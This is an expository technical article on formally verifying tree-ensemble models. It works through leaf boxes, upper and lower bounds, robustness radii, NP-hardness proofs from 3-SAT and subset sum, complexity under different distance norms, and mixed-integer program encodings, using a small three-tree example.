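# Discrete optimisation bounds on tree ensembles and the formal verification of opaque learned models

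## Tree ensembles and the questions a verifier answers

Formally verifying a machine-learning model means proving from its parameters that a property holds for every input in some region, or finding an input for which it fails. Tree ensembles are one of the model families where this works in practice. A tree ensemble's score is the sum or average of the outputs of many decision trees, and the common kinds are random forests and gradient-boosted trees. An ensemble of realistic size is opaque, meaning that nobody can establish its behaviour by reading it, even with every parameter available. But the trees divide the input space into finitely many boxes, and the score is constant within each one. Finding the highest or lowest score is therefore a search over a finite but enormous set of cases, and general tools for such searches can prove bounds on the answer.

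Tree ensembles score tabular data, much of it financial. Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of the AI uses that UK financial firms reported in 2024, about three times the share of any other model type, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms. That share has probably fallen. Generative AI made up 56% of reported systems in the next edition, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), although Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed. According to the textbook chapter *Ensembles*, averaged trees have won every public credit-scoring benchmark of the past fifteen years. *TNF based Spectral Embedding for Effective Application of Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2026) applies forests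 and boosted trees to detecting fraudulent car-insurance claims. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a boosted-tree model at a European retail bank that scores about 4.2 million card payments a day and blocks some of them with no person involved. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) notes that the usual baseline for malware detection is a boosted-tree model that uses hand-designed features of program files.

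In fraud and malware detection, attackers search for inputs that the model misclassifies. A malware author needs only one file that scores as harmless and can keep editing until one does, so a good average detection rate gives limited reassurance. In credit and insurance, the concern is more often whether a rule holds for everyone, for instance that two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute get the same decision. A proof is useful in both settings because neither concern is about average performance.

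### Trees, leaf boxes and sums

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature of the input with a threshold and sends the input left or right. The input ends at a leaf, which holds a fixed number. The comparisons along the path to a leaf confine each feature to an interval, and the set of inputs that satisfy all of them is the leaf box. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, compute the boxes from the top down. The root's box is the whole input space, and each split divides one interval between the two children. The leaf boxes of a single tree cover the input space without overlapping, so every input reaches exactly one leaf.

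Random forests and boosted trees differ in how training builds them. A random forest grows its trees independently on random resamples of the data and averages their outputs. Gradient boosting grows them one after another, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left, and adds them up:

f(x) = β₀ + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h_T(x)

Here h_t(x) is the number in the leaf that x reaches in tree t, and β₀ is a constant. A threshold on f turns the score into a decision. Since an average is a sum divided by the number of trees, a method that bounds sums also handles averages.

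A small ensemble shows everything that matters later. It has two features, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 10, no constant term, and three trees:

- Tree 1 gives +3 if x1 is below 4, otherwise −2.
- Tree 2 gives −2 if x1 is below 6, otherwise +2.
- Tree 3 gives +1 if x2 is below 5. Otherwise it gives −3 if x1 is below 4 and +2 if not.

A total of at least 0 means "accept". A leaf combination is a choice of one leaf from each tree, and there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 of them. A combination is possible only if some input lies in all three of its leaf boxes.

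| Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Sum | Inputs that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 (x1 < 4) | −2 (x1 < 6) | +1 (x2 < 5) | 2 | x1 < 4, x2 < 5 |
| +3 (x1 < 4) | −2 (x1 < 6) | −3 (x2 ≥ 5, x1 < 4) | −2 | x1 < 4, x2 ≥ 5 |
| +3 (x1 < 4) | −2 (x1 < 6) | +2 (x2 ≥ 5, x1 ≥ 4) | 3 | none |
| +3 (x1 < 4) | +2 (x1 ≥ 6) | +1 (x2 < 5) | 6 | none |
| +3 (x1 < 4) | +2 (x1 ≥ 6) | −3 (x2 ≥ 5, x1 < 4) | 2 | none |
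| +3 (x1 < 4) | +2 (x1 ≥ 6) | +2 (x2 ≥ 5, x1 ≥ 4) | 7 | none |
| −2 (x1 ≥ 4) | −2 (x1 < 6) | +1 (x2 < 5) | −3 | 4 ≤ x1 < 6, x2 < 5 |
| −2 (x1 ≥ 4) | −2 (x1 < 6) | −3 (x2 ≥ 5, x1 < 4) | −7 | none |
| −2 (x1 ≥ 4) | −2 (x1 < 6) | +2 (x2 ≥ 5, x1 ≥ 4) | −2 | 4 ≤ x1 < 6, x2 ≥ 5 |
| −2 (x1 ≥ 4) | +2 (x1 ≥ 6) | +1 (x2 < 5) | 1 | x1 ≥ 6, x2 < 5 |
| −2 (x1 ≥ 4) | +2 (x1 ≥ 6) | −3 (x2 ≥ 5, x1 < 4) | −3 | none |
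| −2 (x1 ≥ 4) | +2 (x1 ≥ 6) | +2 (x2 ≥ 5, x1 ≥ 4) | 2 | x1 ≥ 6, x2 ≥ 5 |

Inputs can reach only six of the combinations, which match the six cells formed by cutting the square at every threshold in the ensemble, at 4 and 6 along x1 and at 5 along x2. The true maximum is 2 and the true minimum is −3. The largest and smallest sums in the table, 7 and −7, belong to combinations that no input can reach.

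### Why the sum is opaque

The surviving rows show that the model rejects every input with x1 between 4 and 6, whatever x2 is. Each of the three trees can be described in one sentence, but none of them contains this interval. It arises because Tree 1 stops adding its bonus at x1 = 4 and Tree 2 does not add its own until x1 = 6.

A person can work this out by hand for three trees, but ensembles quickly become too large for that. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) predicted household income from a US social survey, once with a single tree and once with 500 boosted trees of depth 6. The single tree can be written out in four sentences, while the 500 trees need 32,000. The 500 trees explained 55% of the variation in new data and the single tree explained 28%, so the readable model was much less accurate. They quote Leo Breiman, the statistician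 who developed random forests and called them "A+ predictors", and who wrote that "on interpretability, they rate an F".

Reading all 32,000 sentences would not be enough, because the output depends on which leaves can occur together. Five hundred trees with 64 leaves each have 64⁵⁰⁰ leaf combinations, a number with 904 digits. Most of these combinations are impossible, but nobody can tell which by reading the trees. Ensembles of this size are ordinary; the malware detector that accompanies the benchmark *EMBER2024* (2025) has 500 boosting rounds with 64 leaves per tree. It detects 94.48% of malicious files while flagging 1% of harmless ones.

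In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied how hard it is to check whether fixing a given subset of an input's features guarantees the prediction. The check is fast for a single tree but intractable for an ensemble under standard assumptions, even when every tree has constant size. It stays tractable for ensembles of only a few trees, so the difficulty comes from the number of trees.

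### What testing leaves open

Testing a model on a sample of inputs can find a bad output but cannot rule one out. In the worked ensemble, the region that scores −3 covers a tenth of the square, and ten random inputs all miss it about 35% of the time. If a bad region holds a thousandth of the inputs, a thousand random tests all miss it about 37% of the time. Real ensembles have far smaller regions, and a region may contain no data.

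Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, gives an example of faults that held-out testing can miss. Lateral spreading is the sideways slide of ground towards a riverbank or other open face during an earthquake, and the data covered 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake in New Zealand. A boosted ensemble of 100 trees and 2,380 leaves reached 82.5% accuracy on held-out sites. Kumar set four rules that any sensible model should obey, and a logic solver searching the whole range of inputs found violations of all four. One rule forbids predicting spreading where the site is more than 2.5 km from an open face and the shaking is below 0.35 g. Only four training sites met those conditions, and none had spread. At that rate, a held-out test set of 1,459 sites would contain about one relevant case. The solver found an input meeting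 the conditions for which the model predicted a 54% probability of spreading.

Explanations of individual predictions did not expose the fault either. Under a second rule, sites with groundwater deeper than 5 m should not spread. At one violating input, with groundwater at 5.65 m, the model was 91% confident of spreading. SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature, ranked groundwater depth last of the four features. An engineer reading that breakdown would have seen a steep slope and strong shaking, and probably accepted the prediction. This is one small model, and Kumar chose the thresholds in the rules for one city. Still, the result calls a widespread practice into question, since 64% of the firms using AI in the Bank of England's survey relied on Shapley explanations, the family to which SHAP belongs.

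### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the gap

A verifier answers most questions by finding or bounding a maximum. Let M be the highest score the model gives to any input in a region. An upper bound is a number proved to be at least M. If scores above 10 are dangerous and the upper bound is 7, no input in the region can get a dangerous score, and there is no need to compute M exactly. A lower bound is the score of an actual input in the region, which proves that the model can give a score that high. The gap is the upper bound minus the lower bound, and when it is zero, M is known exactly. Questions about low scores work the same way with the signs reversed.

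The quickest upper bound to compute is the sum of each tree's largest leaf value. For the worked ensemble that is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. The input (7, 7) scores −2 + 2 + 2 = 2, which is a lower bound on the maximum, so the gap is 5. Suppose no score may exceed 4. The ensemble meets this requirement, since its true maximum is 2, but an upper bound of 7 cannot prove it. The bound is loose only because it allows x1 to be below 4 in Tree 1 and at least 6 in Tree 2 at the same time. Much of the work in the field is ruling out such combinations without listing them all.

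A sound method never declares a property proved when it is false. A complete method always settles the question if it has enough time and memory. An anytime method gives valid bounds whenever the user stops it. Adding up the best leaves is sound and takes very little compute, but it is not complete, and with the limit at 4 it can only return "unknown". Listing all the possible combinations is sound and complete, but infeasible for 500 trees. Random testing cannot prove a property, though the failures it finds are real. In *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) argue for anytime methods because the problem is NP-complete, so exact answers are often out of reach, and bounds that keep tightening are still useful when time runs out.

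### From scores to a robustness radius

The most studied question about these models starts from one particular input. The robustness radius is the smallest change to that input that alters the predicted class, where the size of a change is the largest amount by which any one feature moves. The input (7, 7) scores 2, and the model accepts it. Lowering x2 below 5 costs one point and leaves it accepted. Lowering x1 to 6 changes nothing, but at any value below 6 Tree 2 switches from +2 to −2 and the total drops to −2. The radius is therefore 1. (Strictly, a change of exactly 1 is still safe, and anything larger can flip the answer.)

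A verifier uses bounds on a score to bound the radius. For an accepted input, the adverse score is the model's score with its sign reversed, so a positive adverse score means rejection. For a trial distance ε, the verifier computes an upper bound on the adverse score over all inputs within ε. If that bound is zero or less, none of those inputs is rejected, and the radius is at least ε. Around (7, 7) with ε = 1, both features stay between 6 and 8, each tree has only one reachable leaf, and the adverse score is −2 throughout, so the radius is at least 1. The input (5.9, 7) is rejected and lies 1.1 away, so the radius is at most 1.1.

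An upper bound on the adverse score yields a lower bound on the radius, and a concrete flipped input yields an upper bound on it. Chen and colleagues likewise distinguish between attacks, which search for flipped inputs and can only bound the radius from above, and verifiers, which bound it from below. They also estimate the radius by binary search, answering the yes-or-no question at each ε, then raising ε after a proof and lowering it after a failure.

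A loose bound on the score reduces the radius a verifier can certify. The input (3, 7) scores −2, so the model rejects it. The adverse score here is the score itself, and the verifier must rule out a total of 0 or more. Within 1.5 of this input, x1 runs from 1.5 to 4.5 and x2 from 5.5 to 8.5. Tree 1 can give +3, Tree 2 gives −2, and Tree 3 can give +2. Adding the highest leaf values yields 3, so the proof fails. But the +3 needs x1 below 4 and the +2 needs x1 of at least 4, so no input can get both, and every input in that neighbourhood scores −2. The crude bound certifies distances only up to 1, while the true radius is 2, beyond which x2 can drop below 5.

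### One neighbourhood or all inputs

A robustness radius applies only to the neighbourhood of one input, so certifying many inputs proves nothing about inputs outside their neighbourhoods. The usual summary figure, verified accuracy, is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose predicted class provably stays the same within a fixed distance. Each of these neighbourhoods has a proof, but the share is a statistic about a sample, which may not be representative of other inputs.

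Global questions range over every input the model could receive. "The model accepts every input with x1 of at least 6" is a global claim about the worked ensemble, and it is true because the lowest score in that region is 1. "Raising x1 never turns an acceptance into a rejection" is also a global claim, but it is false because (2, 2) scores 2 and (5, 2) scores −3. The local results don't reveal this failure, since the radii at (2, 2) and (7, 7) are 2 and 1, which both look reasonable.

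A model that gives different answers over a connected range of inputs cannot have a robustness radius of at least some ε > 0 at every input, because some inputs sit right at a boundary. In the worked ensemble, (6, 7) has radius zero. A useful global property therefore has to require something else. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) studies sensitivity. An ensemble is sensitive if two inputs exist that differ only in chosen features and receive clearly different outputs. Neither input is fixed in advance, so the search has to cover the whole input space.

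Devos and colleagues express local and global questions as one optimisation problem, which is to find two inputs a and b that maximise g(b) − f(a), where f and g are models and constraints limit which pairs are allowed. If f is always zero and b must lie within ε of a given input, the problem is local robustness. If f and g are the same model and a and b may differ in only one attribute, it is a fairness question. Their example is an insurer who wants to know which single attribute can change a middle-aged woman's health score the most, and who should be concerned if that attribute is protected. If f is a trusted model, the problem becomes the comparison that Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022) use to assess safety in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*. On the worked ensemble, changing x1 alone can move the score by 5, from −3 at (5, 2) to 2 at (2, 2), while changing x2 alone can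 move it by at most 4.

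## Why exact verification is hard, and which cases are easy

The ensemble in the worked example has 12 leaf combinations, few enough to list. An ensemble of 500 trees has far too many, so an exact verifier is practical only if it can avoid listing them all. Results from complexity theory, the study of how computing time grows with problem size, make this unlikely for ensembles in general, but several special kinds are easy to verify.

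The evidence that exact verification is hard comes from a problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables with "or". Any of the variables may be negated. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values makes every clause true. No known method always solves it in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the formula's length. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but this question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

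### Turning a formula into an ensemble

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that verifying tree ensembles is NP-complete by writing an arbitrary 3-SAT formula as an ensemble. Verification then means deciding whether any input gets a positive score.

Each variable of the formula becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 means "true". Each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's three variables one after another. Because a clause is an "or", it is false for only one setting of its variables, and exactly one path through the tree matches that setting. If the formula has m clauses, the leaf at the end of that path has value −m and the other three leaves have value +1.

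If an assignment satisfies the formula, every tree outputs +1 and the total score is m. Any other assignment makes at least one clause false. The tree for that clause outputs −m and the other m − 1 trees output at most +1 each, so the total is at most −1. Some assignment therefore has a positive score exactly when the formula has a solution.

For example, the formula (a or not b or c) and (not a or b or c) has two clauses, so m = 2. Each clause has a tree that outputs 1 when the clause is true and −2 when it is false. The first clause is false only when a is false, b is true and c is false. The second is false only when a is true and both b and c are false. Six of the eight assignments satisfy both clauses and score 1 + 1 = 2. The other two each make one clause false and score 1 − 2 = −1. A verifier that finds an input with a positive score has therefore found an assignment that satisfies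 the formula.

The eight clauses that use a, b and c with every possible pattern of negations form a formula with no solution. Each assignment makes exactly one clause false, so every input scores 7 − 8 = −1. Adding up the best leaf of each tree gives an upper bound of 8. That bound equals the number of clauses for any formula, whether or not a solution exists, so it cannot show that this one has none.

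Building the ensemble takes time proportional to the length of the formula, so a fast exact verifier could be used to solve 3-SAT quickly. Checking a proposed input only requires computing its score, which takes time at most proportional to the size of the model. These two facts make the problem NP-complete. Computing the robustness radius is also NP-hard under any distance measure, because finding the nearest input of the other class reveals whether one exists. The construction uses trees three levels deep, but two levels are enough. Deciding whether some assignment satisfies at least k clauses from a list of two-variable clauses is NP-complete, and it can be encoded with one tree per clause that outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, plus a constant of ½ − k.

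Proving that an ensemble is safe can be harder than proving that it is unsafe. A single bad input is a short proof that an ensemble is unsafe. A safe ensemble corresponds to a formula with no solution, and complexity theorists expect that, in any proof system, some such formulas have no short proof that they are unsolvable. If this is true, some safe ensembles have no short proof of safety, and even checking a finished proof could not be done in reasonable time.

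### One tree, few trees or few features

A single tree is easy to verify because every leaf with a non-empty box is reachable and there are no other trees to conflict with. Chen and colleagues compute each leaf's box, measure how far the input would have to move to enter it, and take the smallest distance among the leaves that give a different class. With n nodes and d features this takes time proportional to nd, or just n if the algorithm measures distances while it walks down the tree. Tree 3 of the worked ensemble, taken alone, gives −3 at (3, 7). Its +1 leaf is 2 away, since x2 must fall to 5. Its +2 leaf is 1 away, since x1 must rise to 4, so the radius is 1.

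For K trees with at most n leaves each, Chen and colleagues prove that exact verification takes at most

min{ O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d) }

steps, where O(·) hides constant factors. The first term counts leaf combinations: n choices in the first tree, n in the second, and so on. It stays manageable when there are only a handful of trees. The second term comes from geometry. The K trees have at most Kn leaf boxes between them, and each box has two ends along each feature, which makes 2Kn ends per feature. When several boxes overlap, they do so in a smaller box, and choosing one end per feature fixes a corner of it. There are at most (2Kn)^d such choices, however many trees there are. (Chen and colleagues derive the bound from a graph whose edges join overlapping leaves.)

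The second term helps only when there are very few features. For 500 trees with 64 leaves each, it is about 4 billion with two features but about 10⁴⁸ with ten. It helps with Kumar's lateral-spreading model, whose 100 trees allow as many as 4 × 10¹³⁷ leaf combinations but use only four features. The trees have 2,380 leaves and therefore 2,280 splits, so the thresholds divide the input space into at most 571⁴ cells, or about 106 billion, however the splits are shared among the features. A computer could score every cell, and this small number of cells is probably part of why a logic solver could search the model's whole input range.

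Neither term stays polynomial for the 3-SAT construction, which needs one tree per clause and one feature per variable, so K and d both grow with the formula. No tree in the construction has more than four leaves, so verification can be hard even when every tree is small. Practical ensembles often have hundreds of trees and many features, so Chen and colleagues compute bounds for them instead of exact answers.

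### Stumps and the choice of distance

How hard it is to verify an ensemble of stumps, which are trees with a single split, depends on how we measure the size of a change. So far the robustness radius has used the L∞ distance, the largest amount by which any one feature moves. The L0 distance is the number of features that change, regardless of how much. For a positive number p, the Lp distance raises the size of each feature's move to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root, so L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) works out how hard exact verification is in each case.

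| Model | L∞ | L0 | Lp, finite p above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | linear time | linear time | linear time |
| Sum of stumps | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Sum of deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Stumps are easy to verify exactly under L∞ because each leaf restricts only one feature. Trees 1 and 2 of the worked ensemble are both stumps on x1, and their sum is 1 below 4, −4 between 4 and 6, and 0 from 6 upwards. This sum excludes the impossible combination of +3 and +2, which would require x1 to be both below 4 and at least 6. If Tree 3 were a stump on x2 worth +1 below 5 and −1 otherwise, the maximum would be 1 + 1 = 2, and some input would reach it because x1 and x2 can be chosen independently. Within an L∞ neighbourhood, each feature still varies over its own interval independently of the others. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision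 Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses this to compute exact robustness one feature at a time.

Under an L0 limit, the attacker may change a fixed number of features, say three, to any values. The verifier computes the largest drop in score each feature can cause by itself and adds up the three largest.

With a finite p, the features share one limit on total movement, so moving one feature further leaves less for the others. Suppose three stumps lower the score by 4, 5 and 6 once their features have moved by √3, 2 and √5. Within a straight-line distance of 3, the squared moves may add up to 9, and the stumps use 3, 4 and 5 of that. An attacker who starts with the stumps that lower the score most per unit of squared distance takes the first two, which lowers the score by 9 and leaves 2, too little for the third. Taking the second and third instead uses exactly 9 and lowers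 the score by 11. Choosing the best set of stumps is the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete, and Wang and colleagues show that stumps can encode any instance of it for every finite p above 0.

They also give an approximate method that runs in polynomial time. It divides the budget into small steps and tabulates the lowest score the attacker can reach by using each amount on the first feature, the first two, and so on. Rounding always favours the attacker, so the method is sound but not complete. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) proves that verification under L0 and under every Lp with a whole-number p stays NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles, in which the thresholds of different trees lie far apart.

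### Sensitivity is hard even for stumps

Sensitivity involves two inputs that differ only in chosen features. Earlier work showed that checking it is NP-hard for trees of depth three or more, using a reduction from 3-SAT that does not work for shallower trees. In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) proved that the problem is NP-hard even for trees of depth one when only a single feature may change.

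The hardness proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to a target. For example, the numbers might be 3, 5 and 6 and the target 8. Each number becomes a stump on its own yes-or-no feature, adding the number to the score for "yes" and 0 for "no". One more stump, on the feature being tested, adds −8.5 or −7.5. Switching that feature changes the score by 1, which can change its sign only if the other stumps add up to exactly 8. Choosing 3 and 5 does this, giving scores of −0.5 and +0.5. If no subset added up to 8, the ensemble would not be sensitive to the feature.

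Finding the highest score of the same stumps is easy, since each feature takes its better value. Sensitivity is harder because it requires deciding whether the sum can land inside a narrow window. Varshney and colleagues also show that the sensitivity problem for stumps can be solved in polynomial time if the number of features held equal between the two inputs stays below a fixed limit, because a verifier can then try every combination of their values. A fairness check usually has the opposite form, with one protected attribute changing and everything else held equal.

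Rounding the leaf values of a stump ensemble makes its sensitivity quick to check, because the hardness proof relies on subset sum, which is hard only when the numbers have many digits. If every leaf value is a multiple of 0.001 between −1 and 1, the total of K stumps can take at most 2,000K + 1 different values, so an algorithm can quickly decide sensitivity by tabulating the totals that the fixed features can reach. Rounding doesn't help for trees of depth three, because a reduction from 3-SAT works even with small whole numbers.

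### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness leaves a wide range of running times open. Even if P ≠ NP, a method might solve 3-SAT with v variables in 2^√v steps, far fewer than the 2^v steps of trying every assignment. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, would rule this out. It assumes that 3-SAT needs at least 2^(εv) steps for some constant ε > 0. Combined with the reduction above, it implies that the exponent in an exact verifier's running time must grow at least in proportion to the number of trees, and likewise to the number of features.

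In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis with two different algorithms. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both as

2^O(v · log log v / √(log v))

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than v. If the hidden constant were 1, the exponent would still be three quarters of v at 2⁶⁴ variables.

Verification is still NP-complete, because that proof did not use the hypothesis, but the sharper lower bounds relied on it and are no longer supported. Brunner and colleagues show that slightly weaker bounds hold under an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of Stearns and Hunt (1990). An equivalent form states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with v variables in 2^(v^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0. Brunner and colleagues also prove that if a polynomial-time reduction turns a formula with v variables and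 m clauses into an instance of size about (v + m)^b, then, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, no algorithm solves instances of size L in 2^O(L^(1/b−ε)) steps.

Kantchelian and colleagues build an ensemble that is only a constant factor larger than the formula, so b = 1, and an exact verifier whose exponent grew like L^0.99 would contradict the Satisfiability Hypothesis. A single-parameter version of the rule gives the same limit for the number of trees and for the number of features, so the exponents K and d in the bound of Chen and colleagues are close to the best possible. These limits still depend on an unproved assumption, and a stronger assumption of the same kind was recently shown to be false.

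The reduction turns formulas into ensembles, so a faster verifier would give a faster 3-SAT solver. It doesn't work in the other direction, so the refutation doesn't produce a faster verifier through it. Using a faster 3-SAT solver to speed up verification would require translating an ensemble into a formula that is hardly any bigger, because the new algorithms save so little time that a modest increase in size cancels the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes this obstacle for problems on networks of n points where the solution has to be connected. A natural encoding needs about n log n variables, and at that size the new bounds no longer beat exponential time.

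Tree ensembles translate into smaller formulas. One variable per threshold records which side the input is on, a few clauses per node track which leaf is active, and a circuit adds up the leaf values. If each leaf value has a fixed number of bits, the size of the formula is proportional to L, the number of nodes in the ensemble. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) gives a running time for formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to their number of variables, which for ensembles is 2^O(L/√(log L)). In theory, a verifier can therefore run in time subexponential in the size of the model.

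The new method is slower than listing every combination of leaves at any ensemble size that could occur. With 64 leaves in each of K trees, listing takes 64^K = 2^(6K) steps, while the new method's exponent is at least 64K/√(log L) times the hidden constant. Even if that constant is 1, the new method is faster only when the ensemble has more than 2¹¹³ nodes.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated the formula size at which Anthropic's algorithm starts to beat the best earlier ones. For counting the solutions of a formula with one clause per variable, improvements have lowered this crossover from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ to about 2⁴²⁰ clauses. A 500-tree ensemble would need a formula of very roughly a million clauses, or 2²⁰. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm in a broad class containing Anthropic's can offer a gain on general 3-SAT below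 about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), predicted that the new approach "will never beat CDCL", the clause-learning method inside practical SAT solvers. Ryan Williams of MIT, a long-standing sceptic of the hypothesis, was more hopeful. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), he called the refutation a theoretical result but thought it opened the possibility of much more efficient computing. Majdoddin's figures support Fortnow's prediction for the present algorithms, but they don't rule out a quite different one that would beat CDCL.

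### Why trained models can be easier

An NP-hardness proof shows only that some ensembles are hard. The ensembles built in the 3-SAT reduction look nothing like trained models, because a single bad leaf outweighs all the other trees together. In a boosted ensemble, most trees make small corrections and many leaf combinations give nearly the same total, so there are many good inputs for a search to find. Kantchelian and colleagues note that ensembles from common training methods may be easy to evade in practice. Varshney and colleagues verified the sensitivity of ensembles with up to 800 trees of depth 8, although the problem is NP-hard even for trees of depth 1.

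The difficulty of verification depends as much on the question as on the model. In a small neighbourhood, many trees in a large ensemble have only one or two reachable leaves, as happened around (7, 7) in the worked ensemble, so the problem to solve is much smaller than the model. The difficulty also depends on the limit being tested, because more search is needed only if that limit lies between the output at the best input found and the best bound proved.

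None of this protects a verifier from a model designed to be hard to verify. A supplier could take a formula that encodes a cryptographic puzzle, convert it into trees as Kantchelian and colleagues do, and add them to an ordinary ensemble. The supplier would know an input that triggers the bad output, but even a verifier who had every parameter would have to solve the puzzle to find it.

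## Encoding an ensemble as a mixed-integer program

General-purpose solvers can still do well on the ensembles that people train, despite the hardness results. One way to use such a solver is to write the ensemble as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) cites an estimate that the computation MILP solvers need for the same problem has fallen by a factor of about 10¹¹. Kantchelian and colleagues, who proved that verification is NP-complete, also gave a MILP encoding that works for any tree ensemble.

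### Variables and constraints

An ensemble's score depends only on which side of each threshold the input lies, so the program does not record exact feature values. It has one binary variable for each distinct test "feature below threshold", equal to 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false. Trees that contain the same test share its variable. Each leaf also has a variable, equal to 1 if the input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise.

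The constraints make these variables describe a real input:

- Ordering: if a feature is below one threshold, it is also below every higher one, so the variable for the lower threshold is at most the variable for the higher one.
- One leaf per tree: the leaf variables of each tree add up to 1.
- Splits: at an internal node with test variable p, the leaf variables on the "true" side add up to at most p, and those on the "false" side add up to at most 1 − p. If the test is true, 1 − p is 0 and every leaf on the false side switches off.

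The worked ensemble has three distinct tests, because Trees 1 and 3 both test x1 < 4. Let p₄ stand for x1 < 4, p₆ for x1 < 6 and q₅ for x2 < 5. Tree 1 has leaf variables u₁ (+3) and u₂ (−2), Tree 2 has v₁ (−2) and v₂ (+2), and Tree 3 has w₁ (+1), w₂ (−3) and w₃ (+2). The program for the highest score is

maximise 3u₁ − 2u₂ − 2v₁ + 2v₂ + w₁ − 3w₂ + 2w₃

subject to these constraints, with p₄, p₆ and q₅ each 0 or 1 and no leaf variable below 0:

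| Constraint | Source |
|---|---|
| p₄ ≤ p₆ | ordering of the tests on x1 |
| u₁ + u₂ = 1, v₁ + v₂ = 1, w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1 | one leaf per tree |
| u₁ ≤ p₄, u₂ ≤ 1 − p₄ | split in Tree 1 |
| v₁ ≤ p₆, v₂ ≤ 1 − p₆ | split in Tree 2 |
| w₁ ≤ q₅, w₂ + w₃ ≤ 1 − q₅ | first split in Tree 3 |
| w₂ ≤ p₄, w₃ ≤ 1 − p₄ | second split in Tree 3 |

This program is small enough to solve by hand. In Tree 1 the constraints force u₁ = p₄ and u₂ = 1 − p₄, so the tree contributes 5p₄ − 2. Tree 2 similarly contributes 2 − 4p₆. Their sum is 5p₄ − 4p₆, which is at most p₄ because p₆ is at least p₄. Tree 3 contributes at most w₁ + 2w₃, which is at most 2 − p₄ because w₁ + w₃ is at most 1 and w₃ is at most 1 − p₄. The total is therefore at most p₄ + 2 − p₄ = 2. The input (2, 2) scores 2, so the maximum is exactly 2 and the gap is zero, whereas adding up the best leaves gave an upper bound of 7.

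The argument does not rely on the requirement that the tests be whole numbers, so it also holds for the linear relaxation, which drops that requirement. The relaxation's maximum is therefore also 2. A linear solver proves its bounds the same way, by finding multiples of the constraints that add up to an upper bound on the objective.

The leaf variables can stay continuous because the binary test variables determine their values. At the root, the test result sets the variable for every leaf on the side not taken to 0. The same happens at each node further down until one leaf remains, and its variable must equal 1. Kantchelian and colleagues declare the leaf variables continuous so that the solver never branches on them. This can greatly reduce the number of variables the solver may branch on. A 500-tree forest that Mišić (2017) trained to predict wine quality in *Optimization of Tree Ensembles*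 has 162,936 leaves but only 3,981 distinct tests.

### Why the encoding needs no large constants

A more obvious encoding would include x1 itself as a variable. The constraint "if Tree 1's +3 leaf is active, then x1 is at most 4" would become x1 ≤ 4 + M(1 − u₁), where M is a constant large enough to make the constraint harmless when u₁ is 0. Modellers call this a big-M constraint. (Encodings of neural networks with ReLU units usually need them.)

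Big-M constraints make the relaxation loose because setting a leaf variable to one half relaxes its constraint by half of the constant M. With x1 between 0 and 10, the smallest valid M in the example is 6. Suppose the relaxation sets x1 = 4 and u₁ = 1, which scores +3 on Tree 1. Tree 2's +2 leaf requires x1 ≥ 6 − 6(1 − v₂), so v₂ can be as large as two thirds. Tree 2 then contributes (2/3) × 2 − (1/3) × 2 = 2/3, which brings the total to 3.67, although the true maximum is 1. With ordered tests the relaxation gives 1, as the hand calculation above showed. Kantchelian and colleagues can omit x1 because its exact value never affects the score.

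### Distance as the objective

To find a robustness radius, the program minimises the distance to the original input, subject to the constraint that the predicted class flips. For a rejected input, this means the total score must be at least 0.

The distance from the original input must be linear in the test variables. A feature with K thresholds has K + 1 intervals. The smallest change that puts the feature in a given interval moves it to the interval's nearest end, or is zero if the original value already lies there. Each interval therefore adds a fixed amount to the distance, which can be computed in advance. A constant plus a weighted sum of the K ordered tests can reproduce any K + 1 amounts, and Kantchelian and colleagues solve for the weights one after another.

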